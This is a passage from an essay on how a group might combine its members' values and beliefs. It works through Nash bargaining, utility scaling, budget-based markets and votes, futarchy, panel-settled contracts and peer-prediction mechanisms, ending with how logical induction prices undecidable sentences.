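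If it does fall through, a couple who bargained again from scratch would choose Boston, and someone could charge them a fee to switch. Garrabrant answers that they should remember their plan and turn down the offer. The post describes this reasoning as wise but raises a concern about its demands, because the group has to keep track of possibilities that are no longer open, and discovering a new option can reverse the group's preference between two old ones.

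According to the post, the zeros are also hard to set. Multiplying works only if everyone gains, because two losses multiply to a positive number and could look like a success. Nash's method therefore has to exclude any option that leaves someone worse off than if the talks had failed. It is usually clear what failure means with two people, but less clear with three. If Chloe walks out over the cost of the bridge, Ana and Ben might go ahead without her or give up too, and her zero depends on which they would do.

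## Whose values count for how much

Nash bargaining needs a weight for each villager as well as a zero. Pools of P and Q need weights too, and in a market of Kelly bettors each person's weight is her share of the money. This works well for beliefs because accurate forecasters earn money, which makes up for starting with too little weight. Suppose Chloe starts with 1 per cent of the money in the belief market, the other traders all agree with each other, and her log loss averages 0.1 less per contract than theirs. The ratio of her money to theirs then grows by about 10.5 per cent per contract, and after 46 contracts she has about half of the total.

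Nobody earns money from their tastes in this way. If Ana brings 60 per cent of the money to a value market that never settles, her Q makes up 60 per cent of the group's Q for as long as the market runs.

This difference limits Nesov's claim that priors are as hard to compare as utilities. He is right about questions that evidence will never bear on, and about the period before any evidence arrives, when nothing shows whether Ana's 0.8 or Ben's 0.2 deserves more weight. Everywhere else, a bad choice of starting weights does limited harm. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove an upper bound on the market's total log loss. Starting the best forecaster with 1 per cent of the money instead of 50 raises that bound by 3.9, whether the market runs for ten contracts or ten thousand. In the value market, however, a bad division of budgets can harm the neglected person at every decision.

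### What the total of 1 hides

Priors also have a common scale. Everyone's P totals 1 because something is certain to happen, and a contract that pays £1 whatever happens is worth £1 to both Ana and Ben. Q totals 1 only because Nesov's encoding rescales it. The table shows three ways one person could write the same preferences between two equally likely worlds.

| Utilities of worlds 1 and 2 | Average utility | Q | Distance of Q from P |
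|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.500 |
| 0 and 200 | 100 | 0 and 1 | 0.500 |
| 8 and 10 | 9 | 0.444 and 0.556 | 0.056 |

If ū is the person's average utility, then for each world x

Q(x) − P(x) = P(x) × (u(x) − ū) ÷ ū

Multiplying every utility by 100 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the choice of unit doesn't affect Q. Adding 8 to every utility raises the average from 1 to 9 but leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, so Q moves only one ninth as far from P. How far a person's Q moves from P therefore depends on where she sets the zero of her utility scale.

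Suppose Ana writes her utilities for worlds 1 and 2 as 0 and 2. Ben's preferences are the reverse of hers, but he writes his utilities as 10 and 8. With equal budgets, a linear pool gives world 1 a Q of 0.278 and world 2 a Q of 0.722, so the village prefers world 2. If Ben had written 2 and 0, the result would have been a tie. With 10 and 8, he would need nine times Ana's budget to get a tie. Neither has misreported a preference. Equal budgets therefore don't give people equal influence over the pooled Q until someone fixes the zero points of their utility scales.

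### Ways to fix the scale

There are several ways to do this, and each one makes an assumption about how different people's preferences compare.

| Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome at 0, average at 1 | The step from the worst outcome to the average one matters equally to everyone |
| Worst outcome at 0, best at 1 | The step from the worst outcome to the best matters equally to everyone |
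| Equal variance | Everyone's utilities are equally spread out over the listed outcomes |
| Failed talks at 0, then multiply | What each person would get without an agreement is a fair starting point |
| What each person would pay | A pound matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one |
| Direct judgement | Someone can tell how much better off an outcome makes each person |

Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found equalizing variance to be the most promising way to put moral theories on an equal footing. Newberry and Ord add that such methods can conflict with principles of decision theory, including the principle that removing an option nobody would choose should make no difference. For example, suppose Ana and Ben are choosing an evening out from four options, which they treat as equally likely.

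| | Concert | Quiz | Walk | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next table adds up their utilities on three of the scales. The last row repeats the equal-variance calculation without the film.

| Scale | Total for the concert | Total for the quiz | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst at 0, best at 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Quiz |
| Worst at 0, average at 1 | 3.64 | 2.36 | Concert |
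| Equal variance | 2.38 | 2.24 | Concert |
| Equal variance, no film | 2.22 | 2.34 | Quiz |

Nesov's encoding comes closest to the rule that favours Ana most. That rule favours her because she has a single favourite and dislikes nearly everything else, which makes her average low. Under equal variance, dropping the film, which neither of them wanted to see, changes the choice.

Direct judgement would avoid these oddities if it were possible. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe the same dispute about moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Some philosophers think all theories might measure acts on one universal scale. Others reply that a theory that only forbids or permits acts shares no scale with one that only ranks outcomes. People are more alike than moral theories are, and most of us do compare a friend's broken leg with a stranger's lost umbrella,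 but a market cannot make that comparison from prices alone.

### The cake again

Ngo's cake example is also a dispute about weights, since a weighted sum gives all the cake to Alice or Bob, whichever has the larger weight. Ngo considered letting a coin toss decide who gets the larger weight. But an agent that maximises expected utility cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out. Alice and Bob also could not add a concern for fairness afterwards, because a weighted average of their utility functions cannot include one.

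The commenter who defended equal weights pointed out that cake may cost more to supply to one person than to the other. Suppose Alice and Bob have £12 between them. A coin toss will decide whose cakes cost £1 each and whose cost £2.

| | Cakes for the person with the low price | Cakes for the other person | Each person's expected cakes before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 12 | 0 | 6 |
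| Spend £6 on each person | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Before the toss, both should accept equal weights. After it, one of them gets no cake but would have had three from a separate budget, so that person is tempted to leave, as Ngo worried. If the two bargain before the toss, Nash bargaining supports the commenter's view, since 6 × 6 is more than 4.5 × 4.5. If they bargain afterwards, it favours separate budgets, because 6 × 3 is the largest product that £12 can buy. The answer therefore depends on when they make their deal and whether anyone can hold them to it.

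The commenter's defence also relies on a natural unit. Alice and Bob are in the same position before the toss, so it makes sense to count a cake for her the same as a cake for him. There is no such unit for comparing Ana's liking for crowds with Ben's liking for quiet.

### Three people and one fund

Another approach is to give each person a share of the resources instead of a weight in a sum. Suppose the three villagers have equal claims on a fund of £300. Ana and Chloe want all of it to go to a playground, and Ben wants all of it to go to a library. Each person's utility is the fraction of the fund that goes to his or her favourite. If the playground gets a fraction x, the sum of their utilities is

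x + x + (1 − x) = 1 + x

This is largest when x is 1, so the playground gets everything. The product is x²(1 − x). Setting its derivative, 2x − 3x², to zero gives x = 2/3, so the playground gets £200 and the library £100.

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a proportional split like this is often the right response to moral uncertainty, and note that some philanthropists already distribute large sums in roughly this way. In their example, Jane has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours deworming and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens. On each theory, a dollar given to the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar given to the other cause. If she spends d per cent of her fortune on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d. This weighted sum is highest when she gives soup kitchens nothing.

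The product rule matches the arithmetic of a belief market. Taking logarithms and dividing by three turns the villagers' problem into maximising

2/3 × ln(x) + 1/3 × ln(1 − x)

An investor with logarithmic utility faces the same problem when she must divide her money between equally priced contracts on an outcome and its opposite. If she thinks the outcome has a probability of 2/3, she should put two thirds of her money on it. Three equally rich Kelly bettors would also set a price of 2/3 on an event if two were certain it would happen and one was certain it would not.

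Risk-neutral bettors arrive at the same figure in a pari-mutuel market, where the odds depend on how much money people have staked on each outcome, as at a racetrack. Pennock and Wellman trace this way of pooling beliefs to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale in 1959. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi show that with n equally rich bettors and two outcomes, the price is the median of the bettors' probabilities and the fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. If three bettors hold probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, the price is the median of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which is 2/3.

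The match is exact here because each villager cares about only one project. Suppose Chloe now values a pound for the library half as much as a pound for the playground. If we treat her tastes as a belief, her probability for the playground is 2/3. The Kelly price then falls to 0.556, the pari-mutuel price stays at 0.667, and the product rule gives the playground 0.577 of the fund.

The village would also have to use the price as a share of the fund. If it treated the two projects as equally likely and pooled the original Qs, the playground would have a desirability of 4/3 and the library 2/3. If it then spent every pound on the more desirable project, the playground would get all £300, as it does under the sum.

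### Markets with budgets

The Fisher market is economists' standard model for turning budgets and tastes directly into an allocation. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) defines it as a market in which people with fixed budgets buy divisible goods. Each person buys the best bundle she can afford, and prices adjust until the goods sell out. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives the mathematical programme that finds this allocation when each person's utility is proportional to what she gets. The programme multiplies the logarithm of each person's utility by her budget and maximises the sum, which is the product rule with budgets as weights.

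Like Nash bargaining, the market therefore needs no common unit. *Matching Markets* (2021) also explains that splitting a buyer into two with the same tastes, and dividing her budget between them, leaves their combined purchases unchanged, so buyers gain nothing by splitting. This would matter for Ngo's coalitions, where a person may consist of any number of smaller agents depending on how one counts. If every agent had an equal budget, a person counted as more agents would have more to spend.

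But a Fisher market divides private goods, and a bridge would be shared by Ana and Ben. For shared goods, economists use Lindahl equilibrium. Each person faces her own prices, chosen so that everyone wants the same overall result. In the fund example, Ana and Chloe each pay 50p of every pound spent on the playground, and Ben pays the full amount spent on the library. With £100 each, Ana and Chloe can together afford £200 for the playground, and Ben can afford £100 for the library. Because these prices depend on what people say they want, people have a reason to misreport it.

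Owning a budget protects Ben even when the product rule would give the library nothing. Suppose his utility is 1 plus the library's share, because he would be fairly content without a library. The product becomes x²(2 − x), which is highest when the playground gets everything. At Lindahl prices, he still spends his £100 on the library. Kaczmarek and colleagues build the same protection into their method. They give each moral theory a budget and measure its gains relative to the outcome in which each theory's budget is spent as that theory recommends.

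Deals between theories can still improve on that starting point. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gives half of her money to the best charity by each theory, the effects cancel out. Preventing malaria does some good according to both theories, so spending all the money on that is better by both.

### Votes with budgets

Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits instead of money. One vote on a question costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. People therefore spread their votes across questions according to how much they care about each. Suppose the villagers have 169 credits each. They must choose between the playground and the library, with no split allowed, and set the date of the village fair. Ana and Chloe care more about the date than the playground,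 so each buys 5 votes for the playground and 12 on the date. Ben cares only about the library and buys 13 votes for it. The library wins by 13 votes to 10. If the choice between the playground and the library were the only question and spare credits were worthless, everyone would buy 13 votes and the majority would win.

People can use the credits to show that one question matters more to them than another, but not to show whether Ben cares more than Ana overall, because the village settled that by giving them equal budgets.

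Newberry and Ord have a similar way to avoid comparing strength of feeling. In their moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. Under the voting rule that Ngo borrowed from them, the playground would have a two-thirds chance of getting the whole fund. But the delegates negotiate before they vote, and even a small party's votes are worth bargaining for. Newberry and Ord would have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes would win, so that an option almost nobody wanted could not win by luck.

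Kaczmarek and colleagues show how bargaining can beat the lottery. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin between the two shafts has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both theories would agree to it. (The paper gives these two values as 16 and 8, which leads to the same choice.)

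When no such compromise exists, the authors disagree about whether to use the lottery. If someone is 10 per cent confident that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, one author finds it plausible that she should push him with 10 per cent probability, while another finds this wildly unattractive.

Separate votes can also waste chances to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her theories gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If she makes the decisions together, each theory can concede the one it gives less weight. If she makes them one at a time, neither theory can save its influence for the decision it gives more weight. Newberry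 and Ord note that treating all of one's decisions as a single bargain would solve this problem but be far too complicated to carry out.

The parliament weights each moral theory by a person's confidence in it, and that confidence is a belief that a good argument can change. The village's budgets lack this justification, because no argument about trains or bridges shows that Ana should have more credits than Ben. Giving them equal budgets is an ethical decision, and so is letting them bring their own money to the market.

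### Whether a market is one agent

A group that uses these methods may not have a single ranking of its options. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, in which three equally large parties rank options A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. They call such cycles a major theoretical defect in their proposal.

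Markets avoid cycles, but John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that they need not behave like one agent with a utility function. A market's choices depend on how much wealth each member has, which an outsider cannot see from the prices. Suppose Ana spends all her money on concerts and Ben spends all of his on guided walks. They have £50 each and bet by the Kelly rule on whether the station will reopen, which Ana gives a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.2. If it reopens, Ana has £80 of their £100 and together they spend mostly on concerts. If it stays closed, Ben has £80 and they spend mostly on walks. Their total wealth and individual tastes are the same in both cases.

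The pair also has no preference between those two divisions of the money, because moving from either to the other would make someone worse off. Wentworth compares such a system to a committee whose members all have a veto. Nobody can take the committee through a cycle of trades and charge it at each step, because it never accepts a change that harms a member. Its lack of preference differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would switch options for a penny and the committee would not.

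Wentworth later changed his mind after a fellow researcher persuaded him that the committee misses gains its members could see. Suppose the village has planned a bingo night, and the villagers give these utilities to the possible events:

| | Bingo | Lecture | Picnic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the picnic to bingo. But suppose the only changes on offer are from bingo to the lecture, which Ana vetoes, and from the lecture to the picnic, which Ben vetoes. If each gives up that veto in advance, they can reach the picnic in two steps. They may not know whether both changes will come up, so they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to drop. With the right odds, the lecture stays as likely as before, while the picnic becomes more likely and bingo less likely. Once both vetoes are gone, the group ranks the picnic above the lecture and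 the lecture above bingo, and a utility function can represent that ranking.

This reply assumes that people can make such contracts and keep them. If Ana and Ben disagree about which changes are likely, there may be no odds that suit them both. Another critic objected that a group that plans ahead can avoid the loss without settling every comparison, as long as it never ends up with something worse than an option it has already turned down.

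Even where the reply succeeds, many contracts could leave everyone better off, and some favour Ana while others favour Ben. The members' utility functions do not determine which contract they should sign, so they also need a shared idea of what is fair. Before a market can act as one agent with one set of values, its members have to agree on how much each of them counts.

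## What could settle a market in values

Suppose the villagers have agreed on how much each person counts and have opened both markets. The railway will settle the contract on the station. In the value market, a contract labelled "bridge" is supposed to trade at the group's Q for a bridge, but somebody has to decide what it will pay.

A value contract can't be settled by paying £1 if the village builds the bridge. Such a contract is worth £1 times the probability of a bridge, so trading would drive its price to P even if it were labelled a value contract. If every contract in the value market paid out this way, Q would equal P for every event, every desirability would be 1, and the village would seem indifferent between all its options. Waiting for more facts doesn't help either. Once the villagers know which world they are in, updating by Bayes's rule raises both P and Q to 1 for that world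 and lowers both to 0 for all the others.

A better contract could use the event G, "things go well". Ana's Q for the bridge is her probability for a bridge given G, and people can bet on a conditional probability by agreeing to cancel the bet if the condition fails. The contract would pay £1 if things go well and there is a bridge, pay nothing if things go well without one, and refund the buyer if things don't go well. At a price of q, Ana expects to gain 0.370 − 0.645q, which is zero when q is 0.574, her Q.

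A second design does without G and pays 1p for each point of utility in the world that comes about. Ana would value this contract at 74p if the exchange cancels all trades unless the village builds the bridge. She would value it at 55p if the exchange instead cancels all trades if the village builds it. These prices are her desirabilities on her original scale.

Both designs need somebody to judge whether things went well in the world that came about, or how many points it deserves. Facts about trains or bridges don't provide that judgment. If the world has a bridge and a station, Ana will give it 90 points, Ben 10 and Chloe 40.

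### A measure chosen by vote

Hanson would settle the market with an official statistic. His system, futarchy, has the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs." In *Futarchy*, he proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and that a proposal become law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure.

Hanson explains the mechanism in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023). An agency publishes a monthly welfare figure, which might start from GDP and add leisure, nature and the country's standing abroad. An asset pays in proportion to that figure. For each bill, people trade the asset in two markets. The exchange cancels trades in the first if the bill fails and trades in the second if it passes. The bill becomes law if the asset's price is higher in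 the first market.

Suppose the villagers measure trade and quiet on scales from 0 to 100 and vote on how much weight to give each. A bridge would score 90 for trade and 10 for quiet with the station, and 40 for trade and 80 for quiet without it. Having no bridge would score 50 for trade and 60 for quiet, with or without the station.

| Weight on trade | Market's probability for the station | Price of the welfare asset with a bridge | Price without a bridge | Decision |
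|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 54.0 | 55.0 | Don't build |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 57.0 | 55.0 | Build |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 60.4 | 53.0 | Build |

These prices are expected utilities, with the voted score as the utility, so the village could calculate a P and a Q from this market. But only the vote combines people's values. If Ben thinks a weight of 0.7 on trade is outrageous, he can't make money from that opinion, because the contract will pay according to the 0.7, and he has to wait for the next vote to try to change it.

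Hanson intends this. He told Clearer Thinking that he wanted to change how governments combine information but "leave the value part alone". When the interviewer asked why politicians were needed, since people could say what they care about in surveys, he said that might work too, but he preferred to propose one change at a time. Ngo's coalition divides the work in much the same way, predicting by market and evaluating by vote.

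A contract settled by a statistic also takes no account of anything the statistic leaves out. Chloe's main concern is the cost of the bridge, which the village's formula doesn't include. The formula can also reward the wrong things. If the village measures trade by counting people through a turnstile, the market will favour any plan that sends more people through it, whether or not they buy anything. Even a trader who knows that the extra visitors won't buy anything would lose money by betting against the plan.

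Representatives could also use the measure to get a particular result. In Hanson's example, representatives who want a certain road add a term that raises measured welfare if the road is built. Speculators would then correctly predict that the road will raise measured welfare. Hanson suggests a norm against such specific terms and argues that even the worst case would be no worse than politics today.

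Hanson thinks the biggest weakness of futarchy is that it makes hypocrisy harder. People may vote for a politician who promises to protect nature without wanting much done about it. If voters gave trees a heavy weight under futarchy, they would get more trees, possibly at great expense, and might turn against the system without saying why. Hanson raises this as an obstacle to futarchy's adoption, but it also matters for settlement, because the contracts would pay according to the values people declare in public, which may differ from the ones they act on.

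### A verdict from a later panel

A panel could judge the result without a formula. Hanson's *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* discusses one such proposal, from a 2008 book by Michael Abramowicz. Under predictocracy, the government acts on a market's forecast of whether people will later approve of a decision. Legislators still vote on specific proposals, but their votes only settle the contracts. Abramowicz argues that such judges can consider things that are hard to measure, and that the system can handle decisions too small to have a visible effect on national welfare.

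The contract is then an ordinary prediction about what the panel will say. Its price is an estimate of the panel's verdict, so the panel's procedure determines how the villagers' values combine. Suppose the villagers are considering building a bandstand, and everyone can foresee how each of them will rate it. On a scale where having no bandstand is worth 50, Ana will give it 100, and Ben and Chloe will give it 45 each.

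| How the panel reaches its verdict | What the contract pays | Price | Is the bandstand better than none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One villager, chosen by lot, approves or disapproves | £1 for approval | 33p | Probably not |
| The majority decides | £1 for approval | 0p | No |
| The panel averages the scores | 1p a point | 63p | Yes |
| The panel takes the middle score | 1p a point | 45p | No |

The traders predict perfectly in all four cases. The average favours the bandstand because it counts Ana's enthusiasm as if her points were worth as much as Ben's.

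One advantage of a later panel is that its members will have lived with the result. London and Mohseni's condition is that people should value an option now at what they expect to think of it after reflection. This suggests why a group might want to act on a forecast of its own considered judgment. But the decision can also change who the judges are. If the bridge brings crowds and the crowds bring new shopkeepers, a panel drawn from the village in ten years will contain more people who like crowds. A good forecaster would take that into account, so the market would favour projects that create their own supporters.

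Hanson's objection is that voters have mistaken factual beliefs about what policies do, and legislators pander to them. He expects those mistakes to distort verdicts on old policies nearly as much as they distort predictions about new ones, so a market that forecasts the verdicts will reproduce the mistakes. Futarchy instead leaves questions about policies' consequences to people who lose money when they are wrong.

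Abramowicz replied that futarchy adds another error, because the legislature may define welfare badly, and that nobody can say in advance which error would be worse. Hanson answered that judgments about particular cases contain errors too. He compared writing an explicit measure to drawing a curve through scattered data, where the curve should be simpler the more error one expects in the points. This is a good argument if the villagers' reactions to particular projects are noisy readings of steadier values. But if those reactions are all there is to their values, a simple measure just overrides some of them.

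### Panels that rule on facts

Exchanges already use panels to settle some factual contracts. When traders on the exchange Polymarket dispute a result, holders of a digital token called UMA can vote to decide it. In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Under the rules, the result depended on a consensus of credible reporting, and people disagreed about whether there was one. In July, after more than $200 million in trading, the token holders ruled that he had not worn a suit.

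In an earlier ruling, in March 2025, the token holders decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although the two governments didn't sign one until 30 April. Press reports said that one large holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused to give refunds.

Anyone trading the suit contract had to forecast both what Zelensky would wear and how strangers would use the word "suit". For most contracts, how people use the words hardly matters. Nobody doubts, for example, whether a train has stopped at a station. But a contract on whether things went well for the village would depend almost entirely on how people use the words "went well".

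UMA's voters also have a financial reason to agree with each other. Those who vote with the majority earn rewards, and those who vote against it lose a small part of their holdings. A voter who thinks the outfit was a suit but expects most others to disagree does better by voting no.

### Paying people according to each other's answers

Economists and computer scientists have looked for payments that encourage honesty when nobody can check the answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that paying people simply for matching one another brings out only common knowledge, because people leave out anything they don't expect the others to know.

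Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed a more careful method called peer prediction. Suppose Ana reports that a plumber did good work. The system calculates that her report raises the chance of the next customer saying the same from 50 to 58 per cent, and pays her as if she had forecast 58 per cent. If the next customer is honest, a false report would commit Ana to a forecast she doesn't believe. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

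Srinivasan and colleagues build a prediction market on a similar idea. Suppose the question is whether a new speed limit has made the village road safer. Nobody can observe this directly, because we can't see how many accidents there would have been without the limit.

1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and replaces the current one, q₀, with her own, q.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
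3. When it closes, the last few forecasters each receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is scored against the final forecast, r, and receives

b × [r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

This is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If b is £100 and Ana moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, she receives £16.70 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses £17.19 if it is 0.4. She does best when her report matches the final forecast. In the first case, she would have earned £19.27 by reporting 0.8, but only £14.83 by reporting 0.9. Since she doesn't know the final forecast in advance, she should report its expected value.

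If Ana tells the truth and everyone after her believes it, that average is her own probability. Later forecasters will know what she knows and more, but if she could predict which way the extra evidence would move them, she should already have moved that way. However, two forecasts that agree earn more when both are confident, so she also has a reason to exaggerate and so push later forecasters towards certainty.

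The flat fees deal with this temptation by ensuring that several people with their own evidence always come between Ana and the forecast she is scored against. Their evidence outweighs her influence on that forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many people are needed. If each person has a single clue that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, six later forecasters are enough to make honesty strictly the best strategy. A village of three would be too small to run this market. For an average of about 20 scored forecasters, the market should have a 1/26 chance of closing after each forecast. Each forecaster then has about a 21 per cent chance of receiving the flat fee.

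Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, assuming everyone reasons by Bayes's rule, doesn't mind risk and starts from the same probabilities. The market has other equilibria, including one where everybody repeats the opening forecast. There, q equals q₀ and everyone scored receives nothing, so participants have a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested the market with real people, and called this the most important next step.

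The proof also assumes that each person's private evidence is informative about the true answer, and that once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence gives no further information about another's. Because Ana's near miss on the road and Ben's quiet drive are both evidence about the speed limit, Ana can expect later forecasters to move towards the truth as she sees it.

### Whether tastes are evidence

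On Bradley and List's view, there is a fact about whether lively villages are better. If they are right, people's tastes could be clues to that fact, and the village could treat the bridge like the speed limit. The village would still need more people, and they would have to share their starting probabilities about what is good.

Without such a fact, honesty can be a losing strategy. Suppose the villagers know one another's tastes, everyone accepts the leaked timetable, and each gives a bridge a 50% chance. Their Qs for the bridge are 0.574 for Ana, 0.321 for Ben and 0.421 for Chloe. Ana forecasts first, starting from 0.5. Either Ben or Chloe, with equal probability, will make the final forecast and report their Q honestly, so Ana expects the final forecast to average 0.371.

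| Ana's report | Her expected payment |
|---|---|
| Her own Q, 0.574 | −£4.95 |
| Her estimate of the final forecast, 0.371 | £3.37 |

Adding participants wouldn't help. In the road market, later forecasters learn from Ana's report, but Ana's liking for crowds gives Ben no reason to like them more. The payment therefore rewards her for guessing other people's tastes and penalises her for reporting her own.

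Tastes can still be evidence about how common they are. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, makes use of this. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* gives the score for choosing an answer as

ln(actual share choosing it ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

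The system therefore rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It also penalizes inaccurate predictions.

An example with a much larger village shows why honesty earns a higher score. Either 70 or 30 per cent of its people prefer a lively village to a quiet one, and everyone starts out thinking that these two cases are equally likely. Ana likes crowds, which is a small piece of evidence that most others do too, so she gives the 70 per cent case a probability of 0.7. She predicts that 58 per cent of people will answer "lively", whereas people who prefer quiet predict 42 per cent. If everyone else is honest, the first part of her score will be as follows.

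| Ana's answer | If 70 per cent like crowds | If 30 per cent like crowds | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 0.285 | −0.433 | 0.069 |
| Quiet | −0.433 | 0.285 | −0.218 |

Ana expects her own taste to be more common than other people predict, so she does best by admitting it. *Collective Revelation* notes that this works even for questions such as whether someone prefers red or white wine. The method assumes that each person's taste is like an independent random draw and that everyone knows the odds behind the draws. In the example, people know how the larger village came to be lively or quiet, but they don't know which it is. If they knew that 70 per cent liked crowds, everyone would predict 70 per cent, and both answers would score zero.

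So tastes can satisfy an assumption that signals are linked, but only because they are evidence about the population. The result is an honest poll, and if 70 per cent of people answer "lively", the village still has to decide whether the majority should get its way and whether a strong dislike of crowds should count for more than a mild liking. Even if people could give more detailed answers, such as scores from 0 to 100, the village would not know whether Ana's 90 means the same as Ben's.

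In *Surprising Popularity*, Hanson praises this kind of scoring because it can cover almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. But he worries that it rewards people for joining the largest group that can coordinate on an answer. Looking for the truth is one way to coordinate, but it may not be the easiest. In a daily survey, for example, people could safely repeat yesterday's answer. He suggests questioning people separately, at random times and in unfamiliar words, which would be hard to combine with a market where everyone can see the price.

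Newer methods still start from a question that has an answer. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) presents a mechanism for combining information about events that will never be resolved. Whether such an event happened still has an answer, even if nobody ever learns it, but Ana and Ben's disagreement about crowds may have none.

### A contract that pays its own later price

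In the speed limit market, a contract on "safer" could pay 80p when the final forecast is 0.8, so traders are already being paid according to a later price. The village could try the same thing with Q and let each contract pay whatever the contract costs tomorrow. Traders who don't mind risk would then set

today's price = the expected value of tomorrow's price

Any constant price satisfies this equation. If everyone expects the bridge contract to cost 57p tomorrow, nobody will sell it for less today or pay more. The same is true of 12p or 90p. The equation doesn't include the villagers' utilities, so a price set by accident can last indefinitely. Adding a closing date doesn't tie the price to those utilities if the contract pays its closing price, because the last buyer gets back what she paid, whatever that was.

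*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble with no fundamental value. It also mentions a real market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The repeat experiments took much longer than planned, so the researchers running the market paid traders according to its final prices. Those prices predicted 75 per cent of the results correctly. But the traders had expected real results to settle their contracts, so this success is no evidence that a market can work when everyone knows from the start that it will pay its own price.

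An outside ruling removes the problem, even if it is unlikely. Suppose the village pays the closing price 95 per cent of the time and otherwise asks a panel, which everyone expects to value the contract at s. Traders then set the price p so that

p = 0.05 × s + 0.95 × p

The only solution is p = s, and the same holds whenever the chance of a ruling is above zero. However, traders have little reason to correct mistakes when that chance is small. If the price is 10 pence too high and likely to stay there, someone who sells a contract expects to gain only 5 per cent of 10 pence, or half a penny. If each trade costs a penny, nobody will correct an error smaller than 20 pence.

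The same equation covers the circularity Nesov conceded, where the market influences the verdict that settles it. If the villagers' verdict is 5 per cent their own judgment and 95 per cent a copy of the price, the price should still end up at their own judgment, though only weak incentives will hold it there. If they copy the price completely, the verdict will match any price. The circularity is therefore harmless only as long as the villagers' judgment stays partly independent of the market, and they need a way to combine their values before they have a joint judgment. Logical induction, the model Nesov pointed to, also has an outside check, since proofs eventually settle many of the sentences it prices.

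## How logical induction prices claims that are never settled

A logical inductor also prices undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The parallel postulate, for example, is undecidable from Euclid's other postulates. No proof will ever trigger a payout on a share in such a sentence, but trading still constrains its price to some extent. Contracts on the villagers' values would be in much the same position.

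### What counts as beating the market

*Logical Induction* defines good prices by what no trader can do to them. The definition has four ingredients.

1. A deductive process publishes a list of proved sentences and adds to it every day. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. The market quotes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on every day.
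3. A trader is a program that reads all the prices up to and including today's and decides how many shares to buy or sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never makes an order jump. An efficient trader is one whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It stays possible as long as it labels everything on the list true. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each such share it has sold without owning.

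A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken across all days and all worlds still possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Under this definition a trader can make money without ever receiving a payout. In the paper's example, a trader buys ten shares in one undecidable sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Later a proof appears that at least one of the sentences is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every world still possible, although neither sentence will ever be proved.

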